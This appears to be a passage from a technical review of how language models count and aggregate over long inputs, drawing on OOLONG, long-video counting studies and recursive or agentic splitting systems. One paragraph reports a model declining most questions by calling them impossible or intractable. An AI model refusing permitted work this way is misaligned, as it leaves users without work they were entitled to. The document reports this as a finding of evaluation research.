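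Easy addition, by contrast, inflates the score. Given 7, 12 and 8, almost any current model can produce 27 without using the log, but it may not use 30 sub-totals, or separate counts for every label on every day, as readily. The experimenter should match the number and size of the figures to the intended use, and test the addition separately when the sum is hard.

A model may need to write a sub-total even if supplying it doesn't raise accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues restart a model from different points in its reasoning and measure how often it then reaches the right answer. If the success rate is the same before and after a step, the model can reliably produce that step itself, but it may still need to write it down, as with a long multiplication. If the shop's model counts Monday correctly every time, supplying the 7 won't raise its accuracy, but telling it to skip Monday's figure might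 lower it.

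## Whether the findings hold for long and realistic inputs

The best evidence that a model adds up its own sub-totals comes from short lists of one repeated noun, such as "mango, mango, mango", where the model doesn't have to decide which items qualify. To count how many of a shop's customers sounded angry, a model has to judge every comment and keep count, perhaps over thousands of lines. *OOLONG* tests this combination, but without sub-total prompts.

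### Two kinds of long input

Bertsch and colleagues published *OOLONG* in November 2025 and have since added newer models. One of its two task sets, *OOLONG-synth*, strings together short texts from ten collections, such as app reviews and news items. Each text has a date and a user number but no label, so the model has to work out, for example, whether a review is positive. Some questions are about the whole input, such as which label is most common, while others are about only certain users or compare the labels before and after a date.

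The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length. App reviews average 49 tokens, so an 8,000-token input can hold about 155 reviews and a 128,000-token input about 2,500. To keep the individual judgements easy, the researchers removed every text that two modest models both mislabelled. This removed less than 1% of each collection.

*OOLONG-real* uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long, and each input contains 1 to 24 episodes. The players may discuss one spell over many turns or come back to it much later, so the model also has to recognise when two passages describe the same event.

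For labels, dates, users and comparisons, only an exact answer scores. For numbers, the score is

$$\text{score}(\hat y) = 0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$$

where $y$ is the true number and $\hat y$ the model's answer. An error of 1 scores 0.75, an error of 2 scores 0.56 and an error of 10 scores 0.06. The rule ignores the size of the true number. A model that is always 1% off would score 0.75 when the answer is 100, but only 0.06 when it is 1,000. On questions that ask "how many", scores can therefore fall on longer inputs even if the model's relative accuracy doesn't change.

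### How far the scores fall

The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the models.

| Model | Synth, 8,000 tokens | Synth, 32,000 | Synth, 128,000 | Real, 1 episode | Real, 3 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 23.2 |
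| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the table. The model scored 64% on *OOLONG-synth* at 128,000 tokens when it read the input in a single call. The test used only 50 questions, so the margin of error is about 13 points, and the score is not clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro's.

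The transcripts are clearly divided into episodes, so a prompt could easily ask for one sub-total per episode. But GPT-5 scored only 58.7 on questions about a single episode, so many of those sub-totals would be wrong before the model added them up.

### Whether labelling is the obstacle

Low scores could come from wrong labels or from mistakes in finding and counting the items. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by printing the correct label beside every text in *OOLONG-synth*. The scores of four models rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The gains did not grow consistently with length, as they would if labelling errors accumulated, and GPT-5-nano gained no more than GPT-5. The researchers conclude that aggregation is the bottleneck.

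Aggregation here includes both finding the relevant items and counting them, because a model given every label must still pick out, say, one user's reviews from March. The experiment also can't distinguish a wrong count from an unfinished one. A model that runs out of space while listing 2,500 reviews may still run out when it can copy printed labels, because it has just as many reviews to list.

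Some models don't attempt every question. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often calling the task impossible or intractable, but got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5.2's lower overall score therefore doesn't mean that it counts less accurately, although its accuracy may be higher because it attempted the easier questions.

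### Running out of room

Working item by item is accurate on short lists but uses many tokens on long ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored below the benchmark's guessing baseline on *OOLONG-synth*, yet it beat GPT-5-nano on the transcripts. To find out why, the researchers had another model classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and they checked a small sample by hand. In 56.3% of the traces, DeepSeek-R1 never gave an answer. About three quarters broke off mid-sentence, and 26.6% included back-and-forth about whether the task was possible. DeepSeek-R1 apparently tried to label every item before picking out the relevant ones, and ran out of tokens.

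Other reasoning models had the same problem. With 256,000-token inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its output limit before giving an answer on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 0 at every length in the main results because it almost always used its whole allowance of up to 256,000 tokens on reasoning. The ordinary version averaged 40.7.

More reasoning can help when there is room for it. The reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B scored 59.0 at 8,000 tokens, compared with 42.3 for the ordinary version. GPT-5-nano also did better on short inputs at its high reasoning setting than at its low one. Beyond 64,000 tokens the two settings scored about the same, and at 256,000 the high setting scored slightly lower. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that extra effort leads the model to list a label for every item, which works only while the list fits.

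### What this implies for sub-totals

No published experiment seems to have tried a sub-total prompt on *OOLONG*, so the implications are inferred. The main one is a trade-off between how much the model writes and how much it must work out internally. The rough estimates below are for 2,500 app reviews and assume 5 tokens for a numbered label and 12 for a line with two counts.

| What the model writes | Tokens | What it must do without writing |
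|---|---|---|
| A copy of each review, with its label | 135,000 | Judge one review at a time |
| A numbered label for each review | 12,500 | Find the next review and judge it |
| Positive and negative counts for every 20 reviews | 1,500 | Judge 20 reviews and count both kinds |
| The total only | Under 10 | Judge and count all 2,500 |

Sub-totals would avoid the output limits that stopped DeepSeek-R1 and the Gemini models. But the model would have to judge and count 20 reviews without writing anything about them, which is much harder than counting 20 identical words. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, direct answers were far less accurate when a list mixed target items with others than when it was uniform.

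The position of the question may make this harder still. In *OOLONG-synth*, the possible labels appear at the start of the input, but the question comes only at the end. A model can classify each review as it processes the text, but the users or dates it will have to count aren't given until the question. In the experiments on lists of fruit names, the evidence of a running count was strong only when the question came before the list.

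A long input also needs many sub-totals. Suppose a model divides 2,000 reviews into 100 parts of 20, has an independent 5% chance of miscounting each part by one, and adds the sub-totals correctly. All 100 sub-totals will be right only 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). If the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, they cancel often enough for the total to be exactly right about 18% of the time, and the average *OOLONG* score is about 0.65. If the model's errors are always too low, they can't cancel, and the average score is about 0.28. The same prompt could therefore look fairly good or very poor depending on whether the errors are mostly in one direction, even with 95% of the sub-totals correct.

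### Listing events in long videos

Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) tested a related prompt on long videos in *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting*. They gave 22 models sampled frames and transcripts from 152 videos, each longer than 30 minutes. Some questions required a list, such as all the instruments that people play, and others required a number, such as how many yellow cards the referee shows in a match.

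The best model at counting, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Models that listed well tended to count well too, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both tasks. This is weak evidence that the models count from lists, because a generally better model should do better at both tasks, and the two scores came from different questions. LLaVA-OneVision1.5 8B listed almost as well as GPT-4o (25.5 and 25.9 out of 100) but counted clearly worse (14% and 20% correct).

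The more direct test told models to list the relevant instances before counting them.

| Model | Correct without listing (%) | Correct with listing first (%) | Average error without listing | Average error with listing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLLaVA | 7.4 | 7.9 | 190.3 | 51.9 |
| LongVA-DPO 7B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 21.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.5 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

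All four models improved slightly. GPT-4o's gain amounts to about ten more correct answers out of at most 841 counting questions. LongLLaVA made far fewer wild guesses, but its accuracy barely rose.

Sparse frame sampling may explain why listing helped so little. The proprietary models received about 128 frames per video, or one every 27 seconds for a video of average length. The relevant moments have a median length of about 17 seconds, so they can fall between frames. Neither listing nor writing sub-totals can recover an event that appears in none of the frames.

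Counting accuracy also fell sharply when the evidence for an answer was spread across many separate moments, while the proprietary models' listing scores stayed fairly stable. Tsuchiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to combine evidence even when they find some of it. But the scoring could explain part of the difference. A model that finds five of six events and nothing else gets 91 out of 100 for its list, but a count of five is marked wrong.

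### What the items mean

Even on clean lists, accuracy can depend on what the model is counting. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested four models on lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, personal names, phone numbers and emojis. Every item counted, none appeared twice, and a vertical bar separated each item from the next. The researchers took the difference between a model's accuracy on its best and worst kinds of item:

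$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \max_e \text{Acc}(e) - \min_e \text{Acc}(e)$$

where $\text{Acc}(e)$ is the accuracy on items of kind $e$. The gap was about 41 points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline figure of over 40% therefore describes one model.

The smaller gaps may be noise. The reported figures suggest about 80 lists for each kind of item. If a model were right half the time on all six kinds, chance alone would put its best and worst results about 14 points apart, but chance can't plausibly explain o3's gap. The researchers were surprised that models that counted better on average also had larger gaps, but a model that does badly on every kind of item has little room for a gap.

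The researchers could not remove the effect by giving every kind of list the same number of tokens or by telling the models what the separator was. When they put tags around each item, o3's gap stayed at 41 points and Claude's at about 25. Three of the four models could copy a list and add such tags themselves far more reliably than they could count it. Clear boundaries between items may therefore help, but they are not enough for an accurate count. More reasoning effort hardly changed o3's accuracy. Agents that could count with Python were more accurate overall, but their gaps grew.

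So for sub-totals, a safe part length has to be found separately for each kind of material. Hasani and colleagues chose their part lengths using fruit and animal names, and a list of addresses might need shorter parts. The shop's comparisons could also be biased if one day's returns were mostly of a kind the model counts badly.

### Systems that split the input

If a model can't hold or list everything in a single reply, software can divide the work among several calls. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide it. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and saves the results in other variables. It can then combine the results in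 code or read them and answer.

They tested this on 50 *OOLONG-synth* questions at 131,000 tokens, with GPT-5 writing the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. The table also includes Pham and colleagues' results on their own 50 questions.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder 480B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 44 | 36 | 64 |
| Python session, no calls on pieces | 36 | 43.5 | not tested |
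| Python session with calls on pieces | 56 | 48 | 78 |
| Coding agent (mini-swe-agent) | not tested | not tested | 86 |

The second and third rows give the most useful comparison for sub-totals. The model had the same Python session in both, and being able to call a model on pieces of the input raised GPT-5's score by 20 points and Qwen's by 4.5. This fits the idea that models aggregate short stretches better than long ones. But because the system uses separate calls, the result is weak evidence about what a model does within a single reply.

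Splitting does not always improve results. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the test on 20 questions of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 in one direct call but only 60.0 with the recursive system, partly because it sometimes returned Python code instead of an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1, but the 0 is misleading because the model had found answers and written them in the wrong format. With 20 questions and one run, the exact sizes of these changes mean little, but the results do show that a system's extra steps can cancel out the benefit of shorter inputs.

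Longer inputs also give such a system more chances to go wrong. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), errors in labelling the pieces and merging the results compound as *OOLONG-synth* inputs grow. Even so, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists higher scores for systems that work in steps, based on 199 questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59 when given the full input, 64 as a recursive language model and 72 as a coding agent. The full-input method is at a disadvantage here because the longest inputs don't fit in GPT-5's context window.

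The coding agent that did best with GPT-5.6 Sol was also the cheapest, at $0.22 per question, compared with $0.69 for a direct call and $3.70 for the recursive system. It keeps the input in a file and lets the model run commands and scripts on it. Pham and colleagues don't explain how it solved the *OOLONG* questions, but on another task it collected facts in a table and combined them with a script. They note that *OOLONG-synth* suits this approach because a system can label each record independently and then aggregate the labels. When the task was to find pairs of equivalent programs among 200, the recursive system scored 2% and a direct call scored 44%. The recursive system grouped the programs by purpose but was left with too many similar candidates to compare.

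### Whether models use a figure they receive

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, tested whether a model uses a figure computed for it, since a correct figure doesn't help if the model ignores it. They used 3,969 two-choice questions built from *OOLONG-synth*. Most required counting distinct users or comparing groups of users, where adding the counts for separate parts would count some users twice. Software estimated the figure from the records and gave it to the model, which used it to decide, for example, whether more than 100 users had reported an error.

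The researchers then replaced the figure with one that implied the opposite decision. Qwen3.6 35B followed the false figure on 92.8% of the questions and Gemma 4 31B on all of them. This is strong evidence that models use an aggregate when software supplies it. It is weaker evidence about sub-totals, because the models had not calculated the figure themselves and only had to compare it with a threshold, not add it to other figures.

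Free reasoning over the full records was much less reliable. On the 94 matched questions that fitted in the context window, a chain of thought raised Qwen's accuracy from 53% to 57%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and lowered Gemma's from 80% to 67%. These percentages are calculated from the published totals, which count every question that was too long as wrong. Code written by the models and run on the records answered every question correctly in a set of 1,200.

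### Searching instead of reading everything

Bertsch and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as an agent on the *Critical Role* transcripts, letting it search for individual lines by keyword and run code for up to five steps. It scored 16.2 points lower than a direct call with one episode and 17.7 points lower with two. A search returns only the lines that match best, so it can miss events that a count needs, such as those the players describe in unexpected words. The result is therefore not evidence against splitting the input. A program that sent each stretch of the transcript to the model in turn would miss fewer events, but it could count a spell twice if the players mentioned it again in a later stretch.
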